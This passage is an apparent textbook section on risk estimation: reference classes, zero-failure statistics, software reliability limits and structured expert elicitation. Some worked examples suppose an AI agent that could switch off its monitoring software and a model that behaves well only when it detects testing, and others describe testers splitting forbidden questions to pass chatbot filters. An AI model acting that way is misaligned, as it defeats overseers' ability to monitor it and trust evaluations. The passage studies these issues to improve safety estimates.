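One story proves little, and the expert was relying on memory, but there is also some experimental evidence. New college students predicted, on average, that they would do better than 84% of their peers. When researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, that group's average prediction was 20% lower. These students were still overconfident, even though they had just recalled the relevant facts.

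### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, including how often the bad ones occurred.
3. Place the new project in the distribution. Give it better odds than its class only if there is evidence that it deserves them.

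His data on transport projects show why planners need this. The "uplift" in the table is the percentage a planner must add to the estimated cost to have a given chance of staying within budget.

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Uplift for a 50% chance | Uplift for an 80% chance | Projects behind the uplifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% | 172 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% | 34 |
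| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% | 46 |

Cost forecasts had not become more accurate over the 70 years covered by Flyvbjerg's data. He argues that if poor data and models were the main cause of the errors, forecasts would be too high about as often as too low, and the errors would shrink as methods improved. He blames some errors on honest optimism and others on promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval.

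Consultants first used these uplifts in 2004, when Ove Arup reviewed the business case for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2. The promoter estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. For a rail project, an even chance of staying within budget required an uplift of 40%, to £357 million, and an 80% chance required 57%, to £400 million. If the tram resembled earlier rail projects, it would probably cost more than £320 million.

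Arup then considered whether the tram differed from the other projects in its reference class. Good risk management could have justified a smaller uplift, but Arup found no strong evidence of it. The uplifts were also based on projects ready for final approval, while the tram was at an earlier stage, when costs are less certain. Arup therefore thought even £357 million and £400 million were probably too low.

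The figures in the table are old. According to a notice on Contracts Finder (2019), a UK government website, the official guidance had come under scrutiny for being outdated, partly because it relied on data from 2002. The evidence behind the Department for Transport's *TAG* guidance has since changed, so anyone budgeting a real project needs the newer figures.

The inside view can also be accurate late in a project. A study of British railways for the Department for Transport recommended uplifts mainly for the early stages, because cost forecasts were quite accurate once planners had done a proper quantitative risk assessment. Uplifts also won't stop a promoter who understates costs on purpose, since he can pick a favorable reference class. Flyvbjerg wants independent reviewers to apply the method, and he wants penalties for people who keep producing misleading forecasts.

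### When reference classes disagree

The British system classed guided buses with roads if they ran on wheels and with rail if they ran on tracks. For an 80% chance of staying within budget, a £100 million project would need £132 million if classed with roads and £157 million if classed with rail. If £160 million is available, the planner can ignore the difference. Otherwise, she should ask why rail projects overrun more and whether her project shares the cause.

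Estimators often have no objective way to decide which past cases are similar enough to use. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building an aircraft's computerised flight controls, and say that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity. A large class of old products is a poor guide if the new one has an important feature that none of them had. The best an estimator can do is explain her choice of class and show how much it affects the estimate, as Feynman did when he halved the rocket failure rate to allow for immature designs.

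She can also combine a broad class with a narrow one. Suppose testers broke 30 of 40 earlier safeguards at other companies (75%) but only one of five at the company releasing the chatbot (20%). Five cases are too few to rely on alone, so she might count the other companies' record as four extra safeguards, three of them broken. Her estimate is then (3 + 1) / (4 + 5), or 44%. If she counts that record as one case instead, the estimate is 29%, and if she counts it as 20, it is 64%.

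That wide range comes entirely from a judgment about how similar the companies are. She should settle the classes and weights before calculating the answer, because otherwise she could easily keep adjusting them until the answer looks right. If the range crosses a threshold that matters to the decision, the director should see all of it.

### When nothing has failed yet

If testers had broken none of the company's five earlier safeguards, the observed failure rate would be 0%. But five successes can't show that failure is impossible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the chance of failure on the next trial as

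(failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

For five trials without a failure, this gives 1/7, or 14%. The calculation is the same as before, except that it now adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule to a software development method that has succeeded in all ten of its projects. The rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next project will fail.

Laplace's rule assumes that, before the first trial, every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Another standard starting point adds half a failure and half a success to the observed counts. After 300 trials without a failure, it gives an estimated failure rate of 0.17%, while Laplace's rule gives 0.33%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such supposedly neutral starting points can give conflicting results and recommends using whatever real information is available.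 For instance, counting the other companies' record as four cases makes the estimate for the chatbot 3/9, or 33%, more than twice what Laplace's rule gives.

The "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no failures have occurred. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality in their operations. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can say only that the death rate is probably below 5%. The approximation works well for more than about 30 trials.

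Treating the upper limit as a best estimate can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the standard operation kills 3% of patients. If the surgeon takes the upper limit of 5% as the risk of her new operation, she will abandon it, although the estimate from Laplace's rule is only 1.6%.

### 300 clean runs of an AI model

Suppose a company gives an AI agent 300 office tasks that the agent could finish faster by switching off the software that monitors it, and the agent never switches it off. The table shows what the company could conclude from this result, and from longer records in which the agent never switches off the software.

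| Clean runs | Laplace's estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.1% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.00033% | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |

The 300 runs support a failure rate below about 1%. If customers ran a million such tasks, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 failures. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

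A company can run many copies of a model at once, so 300,000 runs may be affordable. Checking them is harder, because human reviewers would need 50,000 hours at ten minutes per run. An automatic checker would be faster, but if it misses half of all failures, the upper limits in the table double.

The limits also hold only if the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the agent nearly always does the same thing when a task is repeated, the company has learned about as much as from 30 runs, and the upper limit is closer to 10%. If the agent fails and the company retrains it, the count should start again. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period without failures can show that it hasn't.

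The most doubtful assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Users may give the agent tasks that nobody thought to test, and attackers search for whatever makes it fail and share what they find. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose it detects 270 of the 300 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it detects no test, so the upper limit for real use is about 10%. If it detects all 300, the company has learned nothing about real use, and 300,000 more tests of the same kind would not help. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, similarly doubt that observing a model in the laboratory can give certainty about its behaviour elsewhere.

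### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Even with perfectly realistic tests, nobody could run enough of them to confirm the low failure rates that some industries require. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for someone who knows nothing else about a program, a failure-free test of any length gives only an even chance that the program will run for the same length of time again without failing. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

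Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the common ones show up first. In one set of test data for a command and control system, the estimated average time between failures reached 289 units of time after 6,380 units of testing. It reached 1,054 after 74,364 units, so nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average less than fourfold.

Other evidence, such as a developer's good record, adds some confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that it can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and then believes it will probably run for a million without failing must have believed nearly the same thing before the test. Littlewood and Strigini accept that extremely reliable software can exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but engineers knew this only because very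 many switches had been in use.

Testing can still help engineers set a number. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a system that receives one input a month, the necessary tests could in theory be finished in 16 days if each took a tenth of a second. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can't, they can design the larger system so that it doesn't depend on the software being nearly perfect. British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

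### Breaking the event into steps

When an event has few precedents, an estimator can sometimes divide it into steps that have more. Suppose a tester has to get past three layers to obtain a forbidden answer: a filter on the user's message, the model's training to refuse, and a filter on the model's reply. If the tester has a 10% chance of getting past each layer, multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

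Multiplying the layers' separate probabilities is correct only if getting past one layer makes it no easier to get past the next. A tester who disguises a question well enough to get past the first filter may well get past the others with the same disguise. Each probability should therefore assume that the tester has already passed the earlier layers. If those probabilities are 10%, 50% and 60%, the chance of passing all three layers is 3%, which is 30 times the 0.1% estimate that treats the layers as independent.

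Butler and Finelli give a more extreme example, in which three separately written programs vote on every output. Each program runs once a second and errs once in a million runs. If the programs' errors are independent, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If the errors are not independent, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs and found that different versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for every programmer. Testing can easily miss these shared failures. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that would fail together about once in ten billion hours if their errors were independent, but actually do so once in ten million hours. Testers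 who ran them for 100 years would most likely never see them fail together.

The estimator can also leave out a route. A tester might split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, so that no layer examines the whole. If that has a 2% chance of working, the total rises from 3% to about 5%. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers often base their model of a system on its design, so the model omits whatever the designers overlooked. They suggest estimating the chance that the model's assumptions hold and, to be cautious, treating every case where they don't hold as a failure. An estimator who is 95% sure that her list of routes is complete would report about 10%.

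Both mistakes are common in work on AI. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risks tend to leave out how the probabilities of different events depend on one another, and that published scenarios seldom cover the whole chain from the source of a risk to the harm.

A base rate can help an estimator notice that she has overlooked a weakness shared by several steps or left out a route to failure. If multiplying the steps' probabilities gives 1 in 1,000 but testers have broken most comparable safeguards, she should look for either mistake before reporting the lower figure.

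## Asking experts for probabilities

Sometimes the base rate rests on too few cases to use alone, or the new case differs from past ones in a way the data do not cover. An estimator then has to ask people who know the subject. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining their probabilities and their reasons.

M. Granger Morgan, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has run expert elicitations on subjects from climate change to the cost of small nuclear reactors. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he warns that people can know a lot about a topic and still have little basis for predicting it, especially when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. In the chatbot example, a chemist could judge whether a forbidden answer is correct but may have no idea how many customers will try to get one.

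Morgan also warns against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. It helps when a decision is due before anyone could finish the research. If the chatbot company can hire 20 testers next month, it should do that before asking a panel to guess what the testers would find.

### Choosing the panel

Reputation can be a poor guide to accuracy, though organisers tend to look for the most eminent people. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of coral-eating starfish. They later compared the answers to 13 questions with the data. Neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own knowledge predicted accuracy.

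Participants named colleagues they considered experts, but the most accurate and best-calibrated people were not among those named. They recommended 85 men and 37 women, but the median man's 80% ranges contained the true value only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the median woman, whose ranges were somewhat wider. Everyone who took part knew enough to understand the questions, so these results don't show that knowledge is useless.

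The organiser of an expert panel should try to cover the main schools of thought. Morgan does this from his own reading of the literature. He points out that a panel, unlike an opinion poll, isn't meant to be a representative sample, so it means little that six out of eight members hold some view.

A panel can be small. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, suggests four to eight people. In the reef exercise run by Hemming and colleagues, randomly formed groups of five to nine did about as well as all 58 people who finished. About a quarter of the original participants had dropped out, so Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people for each group. For panels that meet, O'Hagan advises against inviting anyone who will naturally defer to another member. Someone whose opinions are too fixed for discussion can contribute in writing instead.

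Panel members should also declare any interest in the answer. The engineer who built the chatbot's safeguard may know its weak points better than anyone, but he wants it to pass. He could supply evidence and answer the panel's questions without giving an estimate.

### Evidence and practice

Experts give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily, such as recent events and their own work. To counter this, the organiser sends everyone the same evidence file, asks them what is missing and circulates a final version. Morgan often brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer conflicts with a research group's results. Sometimes the expert had forgotten those results, but more often he explains why he doesn't trust them, which is useful to have on record.

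Experts need practice in stating probabilities. The European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at a Delphi exercise with probabilities failed because it relied on detailed instructions sent by email. According to O'Hagan, the answers showed that the experts had either not read or not understood the instructions. He now has experts work through a practice question before the real one.

The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in the US government's geopolitical forecasting tournament. The team randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or none. The training took less than an hour and covered topics such as comparison classes and learning from past mistakes. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the tournament's four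 years.

If an untrained forecaster would have had a Brier score of 0.20, an hour of training would lower it to between 0.18 and 0.19. That improvement is well worth the hour, but it won't turn a poor forecaster into an excellent one. We also can't learn much from the trial about forecasts of rare events, because errors in those forecasts barely change the Brier score.

### The first estimate and the four-step question

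Each expert answers alone, and in numbers because people use words like "likely" to mean very different probabilities. Morgan cites an exercise in which senior advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the lowest probability they would call "likely", and their answers spanned four orders of magnitude.

An expert who gives a best guess first will probably give too narrow a range, because people tend to stay too close to the number they start from. Morgan therefore asks for the best guess last. He illustrates the method with a colleague who says that driving to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and he raises his maximum to 65 minutes.

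Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, studied a format with four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The fourth question lets experts choose their own confidence level, because people find it hard to produce a range for a level someone else set. O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow Airport. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others gave one they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes, although "almost sure" should have meant a longer time.

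Suppose the chatbot company plans to hire 200 testers and asks an expert how many will get past the safeguard. She says at least 4, at most 30, and most likely 10, and is 60% confident in that range. Another expert might be 90% confident in his, so the organiser rescales both to a common level, usually 80%. If *c* is the expert's stated confidence, the formulas that Hemming and colleagues used are:

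new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 80/c

new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 80/c

80/60 is 1.33, so the new lowest value is 10 − 6 × 1.33, or 2, and the new highest is 10 + 20 × 1.33, or about 37. If she had been only 40% confident, the lower limit would have been −2, and the organiser would have set it to zero.

The formula is used for convenience and may not match the expert's actual uncertainty. If her uncertainty followed a bell curve, for example, going from 60% to 80% confidence would widen the range by a factor of 1.52 instead of 1.33. The organiser should therefore show her the new range and let her change it.

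The expert's best guess of 10 in 200 is a 5% chance per tester. If the testers' results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 64%. The ends of her rescaled range give chances of 18% and 98%. A director who saw only the 64% would not know how uncertain the expert said she was.

The four questions reduce overconfidence but do not remove it. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies with 21, 24 and 34 experts, who predicted rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. The experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. That is much better than in most earlier studies, though those had different participants and questions. Across two of the studies, the four-question format did better than a three-question format by 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or close to zero.

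The fourth question works only for quantities that someone will later measure, so it can't be used for the probability of a one-off event. It is often better to ask for a frequency, as in this example, and calculate the probability from the answer.

### Sharing reasons and estimating again

After the first round, the organiser shows the experts one another's estimates and reasons, without names. The reef study used a graph for each question. For ten days the participants emailed comments to a facilitator, who sent each group a daily digest and asked people with high or low estimates to explain them.

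Some of the largest disagreements came from mistakes. One participant predicted 60 starfish per survey tow, then corrected this to 0.6 after seeing the other estimates. The true figure was 0.14. Two questions were ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had checked the wording, and the facilitator clarified them before the second round.

The participants then estimated again in private. Of the 44 who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% of the time after it, without becoming wider. The study had no control group that revised its answers without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

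The organiser should record each estimate, the reasons for it and what changed after discussion. In an example from O'Hagan's own work, five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 in the UK would change by 2035. As a group they gave a 20% chance that it would rise by more than 4%, although four of the five had individually given it at least 25%. O'Hagan questioned this and they had reasons, but nobody wrote the reasons down. He concedes that a reader of the record would rightly wonder whether the figure was defensible.

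### Delphi, IDEA or SHELF

Organisers usually follow a published protocol. The main ones differ mostly in how much the experts talk and in who produces the final answer.

| Step | Delphi | IDEA | Sheffield framework (SHELF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | Private | Private, often with the four-step question | Private: a plausible range, then values that divide it into equally likely parts |
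| Exchange | Anonymous summaries and limited comments | Anonymous estimates, then a facilitated discussion | Facilitated discussion, preferably face to face |
| Second estimate | Private, sometimes over several rounds | Private, one round | The group agrees on one distribution |
| Final answer | Organiser pools the estimates | Organiser pools the estimates | The agreed distribution |

Discussion lets experts correct mistakes and learn from each other's evidence, but it also lets a senior or talkative member pull the group toward a bad answer. A group that is trying to agree may also settle on a range that is too narrow. The Delphi method reduces these dangers by limiting contact between experts, but this prevents much of the learning.

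Discussion can make experts less confident, as *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* found in a study of risks to bays in New Zealand. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of social pressure in their reef study. If anything, participants were too attached to their first answers, changing a median of only three of their 13 best guesses.

In SHELF, the facilitator asks the experts what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing their estimates and hearing the whole discussion. The experts can agree on an answer even if their own opinions still differ. O'Hagan, who helped to develop SHELF, says that in his experience groups have always managed to do so. He also argues that the result at least represents a coherent point of view, while an average of several experts' distributions may not match what any of them believes. But a weak facilitator can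 let the loudest member of the group decide what the observer would believe.

O'Hagan accepts that nobody can say which protocol is most accurate, because a fair test would need many experts, assigned at random, answering many questions in their own field. The choice therefore depends mostly on circumstances:

- Delphi suits a panel that cannot meet, or one whose junior members would defer to the senior ones.
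- IDEA suits a small budget and experts in several countries. The reef study took five weeks and needed only a conference call, email and forms. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use it for cyberattacks that involve AI, and also try language models as estimators.
- SHELF suits a few quantities that matter a great deal, when a skilled facilitator is available and the experts can spare a day.

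IDEA keeps every expert's final estimate on record, which helps when the decision is contentious because readers can see how much the experts still disagree. It can also give more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. In SHELF, the group decides which opinions deserve more weight.

### What went wrong with the Reactor Safety Study

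A dispute over nuclear power showed the dangers of informal expert judgment. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final version of the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as the Rasmussen report, which relied heavily on expert judgment where data were missing. Critics attacked its calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to the NRC's history, the group praised the study's method but called some calculations "indefensible". It also criticised the executive summary for its "soothing tones", which did not reflect the uncertainty in the estimates.

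Lewis explained the main complaint on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, a US television programme. His group was sure that the study had "greatly understated the uncertainty", but had no reason to think that it had put the risk of an accident too high or too low.

The study's defenders disputed the word "greatly", but some of their own figures supported Lewis. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that its error ranges were 13 times too narrow. An estimate can therefore overstate a risk and still give readers far too much confidence in it.

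The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, examined the risk of severe accidents at five US nuclear plants. Its organisers designed a new elicitation procedure in response to the criticism. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, list its principles, including choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to avoid common biases and documenting the findings fully. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* reports that the new procedure allowed the comprehensive uncertainty analysis that the earlier study had lacked.

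A study of five reactors involves far more uncertain quantities than any panel could discuss, so the organisers concentrated the new procedure on the issues they expected to contribute most to the risk. Project staff acted as the panel for some of the others. Eliciting even one quantity takes a long time. In O'Hagan's workshop on long-term illness, preparation took the whole morning, and the five experts did not start on the main question until 14:15.

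O'Hagan describes a way to decide which quantities need a full elicitation. The organisers first make a rough estimate and range for every quantity. They then move each quantity to the ends of its range and see how much the final risk changes. Only the quantities that change it substantially need a full elicitation.

### Signs of a bad elicitation

A reader can often spot a poor elicitation from its record. One sign is answers that cluster around a number the experts saw beforehand. O'Hagan asked about 180 people how likely it was that more than 8 million Muslims lived in England and Wales, and how likely it was that more than 2 million did. Those who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. If the chatbot panel's briefing includes management's expected failure rate of 2%, estimates between 1% and 4% may reflect little more than that figure.

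How a question divides up the possibilities can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people assigned probabilities to reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers merged several reasons into "all other problems", people gave higher probabilities to the reasons still listed. A panel that sees a list of three ways to defeat a safeguard will probably give too little probability to unlisted ways.

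Another warning sign is several experts giving the same argument in nearly the same words. They may have copied it from the evidence file or from one another, and the organiser has learned about as much as from one expert. O'Hagan tells facilitators that an argument doesn't become twice as valid because two people make it. He also watches for a group whose final range is narrower than the spread of its members' first estimates. Unless something in the discussion explains the narrower range, the members may simply have persuaded one another to agree.

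Some experts give the same probability however severe the accident is or however long the period. An expert who puts the chance of a serious accident at 2% over one year and 2% over ten years can't be right about both, unless nearly all the danger falls in the first year. A steady risk of 2% a year comes to about 18% over ten. Someone who gives the same probability to an accident that kills at least 10 people and one that kills at least 10,000 is probably reacting to the word "accident". An organiser can test for this by giving different versions of the question to different experts.

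The most serious fault may be in how the panel is chosen. Suppose half the experts in a field put a risk at about 2% and the other half at about 20%. A panel with four members from the first camp and one from the second averages 5.6%, while the reverse gives 16.4%. A sponsor who wants approval can get the lower figure without anyone lying or breaking the protocol. Someone with no stake in the plan should therefore choose the panel, and the record should list who was invited and why.

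Morgan would often show the decision-maker the full range of opinion instead of an average, because when experts hold different theories, the average may be one that none of them would accept. He warns especially against combining their distributions before feeding them into a non-linear model, whose output does not change in proportion to its input. As a simplified example with single estimates, suppose one expert thinks each tester has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguard, and another thinks 19%. Their average is 10%, which implies an 88% chance that at least one of 20 testers gets through. Working out each expert's answer first gives 18% and 99%, which average 58%.

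 The director should see the 18% and the 99% as well, because the experts disagree about whether the safeguard works at all.

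## Testing, weighting and combining experts

When one expert's answer implies 18% and another's implies 99%, the director needs a way to decide how much weight to give each. An organiser can test the experts on seed questions and give more weight to those who do well. If she can't test them, she can combine their estimates by a fixed rule, which also works when each expert has given only a single probability.

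### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way of testing experts is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. For every seed question, each expert gives three values, which the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four bins. Over many questions, a calibrated expert should find 5% of the true answers in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

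The organiser works out the share of true answers that actually fell in each bin, *s*, and compares it with the expected share, *p*:

D = Σ s × ln(s / p)

calibration score = the chance that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2N × D

*D*, the relative entropy, is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. *N* is the number of seed questions. If an expert's percentages are right, 2*N* × *D* roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. The calibration score is the resulting p-value, which estimates how often such an expert would do at least this badly by luck, so a high score is good.

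Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions and the bins hold 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers. D is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 2N, which is 20, gives 0.89, and the calibration score is 0.83. This is the highest possible score with ten questions, because a score of 1 would require the bins to hold 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 answers. If the bins hold 3, 2, 2 and 3, then 2N × D is 15 and the score is about 0.002.

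| True answers in the four bins | Answers outside the 5–95% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 0, 9, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.002 |

The expert in the last row gave ranges that were far too narrow. She claimed 90% confidence in each, but six of the ten missed the true answer. If they had really been 90% ranges, six or more misses would happen in only about one in 6,800 sets of ten questions. Someone who prepared for anything up to her 95% value would have been underprepared three times in ten, rather than the one time in twenty she had stated.

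Ranges that are too wide are harder to detect. An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers still scores 0.55, because a calibrated expert would also achieve this about a third of the time. The fourth row shows an expert whose ranges always contain the true answer but whose middle value is nearly always too high.

Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two experts who gave the same ranges for ten questions but different middle values for four of them. One expert got all four middle values exactly right but scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83, because the method counts an exact hit as falling in the lower of the two middle bins. Hanea and Nane also show that the chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation with only ten questions, and suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

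*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected the results of 49 professional studies in which 530 experts answered seed questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05.

### From scores to weights

An expert could get a decent calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores informativeness, or how concentrated an expert's answers are. The organiser takes the smallest range that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score is the relative entropy between the expert's distribution and a flat one over the extended range. If that range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1.

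An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score

provided the calibration score is above a cut-off. Otherwise the weight is zero.

Suppose the expert with the 0.83 calibration score has an information score of 0.55, and the one with 0.002 has an information score of 1.1. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives about 0.46 and 0.002, so the second expert gets less than half a percent of the weight despite being twice as informative. Calibration scores in a panel often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a few times, so calibration nearly always determines the weights.

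The organiser then averages the experts' distributions using these weights. A common mistake is to average the values instead. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both 0 to 1 and 10 to 11 as likely ranges.

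The cut-off is there to encourage honesty, because with it an expert can maximise her expected weight in the long run only by stating what she believes. The theory doesn't determine the cut-off's value, so the organiser usually tries each possible value and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

A cut-off on calibration scores can remove nearly every expert. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* reports that 11 experts answered 15 seed questions for a study of whether invasive carp would take over Lake Erie. Nine of them had calibration scores above 0.05, but the procedure gave one expert all the weight. The combination still did well when the analysts removed that expert and recalculated, so the result was fairly robust. But a director may find it hard to defend a decision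 that rests on one person when eight others also scored above 0.05. Some practitioners set the cut-off low enough for everyone to keep some weight. Cooke says this has worked well, though it doesn't quite fit the theory.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Weights chosen to fit a set of seed questions will do well on those questions. A fairer test is to calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and score the combination on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) applies this test to 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. It uses 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to test them, and averages the results over every possible split.

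Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen about one time in a thousand. When Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42 of them.

On the original questions, the combined score (calibration times information) was typically 3.4 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights, but on the held-out questions it was only 1.4 times as high. All of the advantage on held-out questions came from narrower ranges. In the larger set of studies, the average calibration score on held-out questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Both are respectable, though a test of two or three questions is too short to reveal much overconfidence. Someone whose main concern is a rare disaster may prefer the equal-weight ranges, because they are wider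 and at least as well calibrated.

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the weights worked on new questions and whether they gave experts a reason to answer each one honestly. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in only 9 of his 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

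Cooke replied that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights, because it helps whoever got the missing question wrong. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. The tosses so far have split evenly, so the experts deserve equal weight and their combined estimate is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The combined estimate for heads rises to 68%, leaving 32% for the removed tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the combination always predicts the removed toss worse than a 50% estimate would.

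The reply shows that Clemen's test is biased but not how much the bias affected his result. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, also ran a different test on 13 studies that each had at least 16 seed questions. He split each study's questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of at least 21 wins. The probability of at least 20 is 0.0047, which is still low.

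Another doubt is whether some experts are better than others or just luckier. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling each question's answers among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score would be above the median for shuffled panels in about half of the studies. It was above the median in 42 of 49. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels, where testing wouldn't help to choose between experts.

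This is good evidence that testing finds real differences in skill. But most of it comes from Cooke and his collaborators, and other researchers' results have been less consistent. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but not when they extended their analysis to 40. They also report that some of Lin and Cheng's figures don't match the original studies. An organiser can run the held-out test on her own panel. Colson and Cooke suggest that she might use equal weights if performance weights do better only on the questions used to set them.

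### Do seed questions resemble the real ones?

All these tests use experts' performance on some seed questions to predict their performance on others. Researchers can rarely check the answers to the real questions, because people ask experts mainly when nobody can measure the answer in time. The case for performance weights therefore depends on how similar the seed questions are to the real ones.

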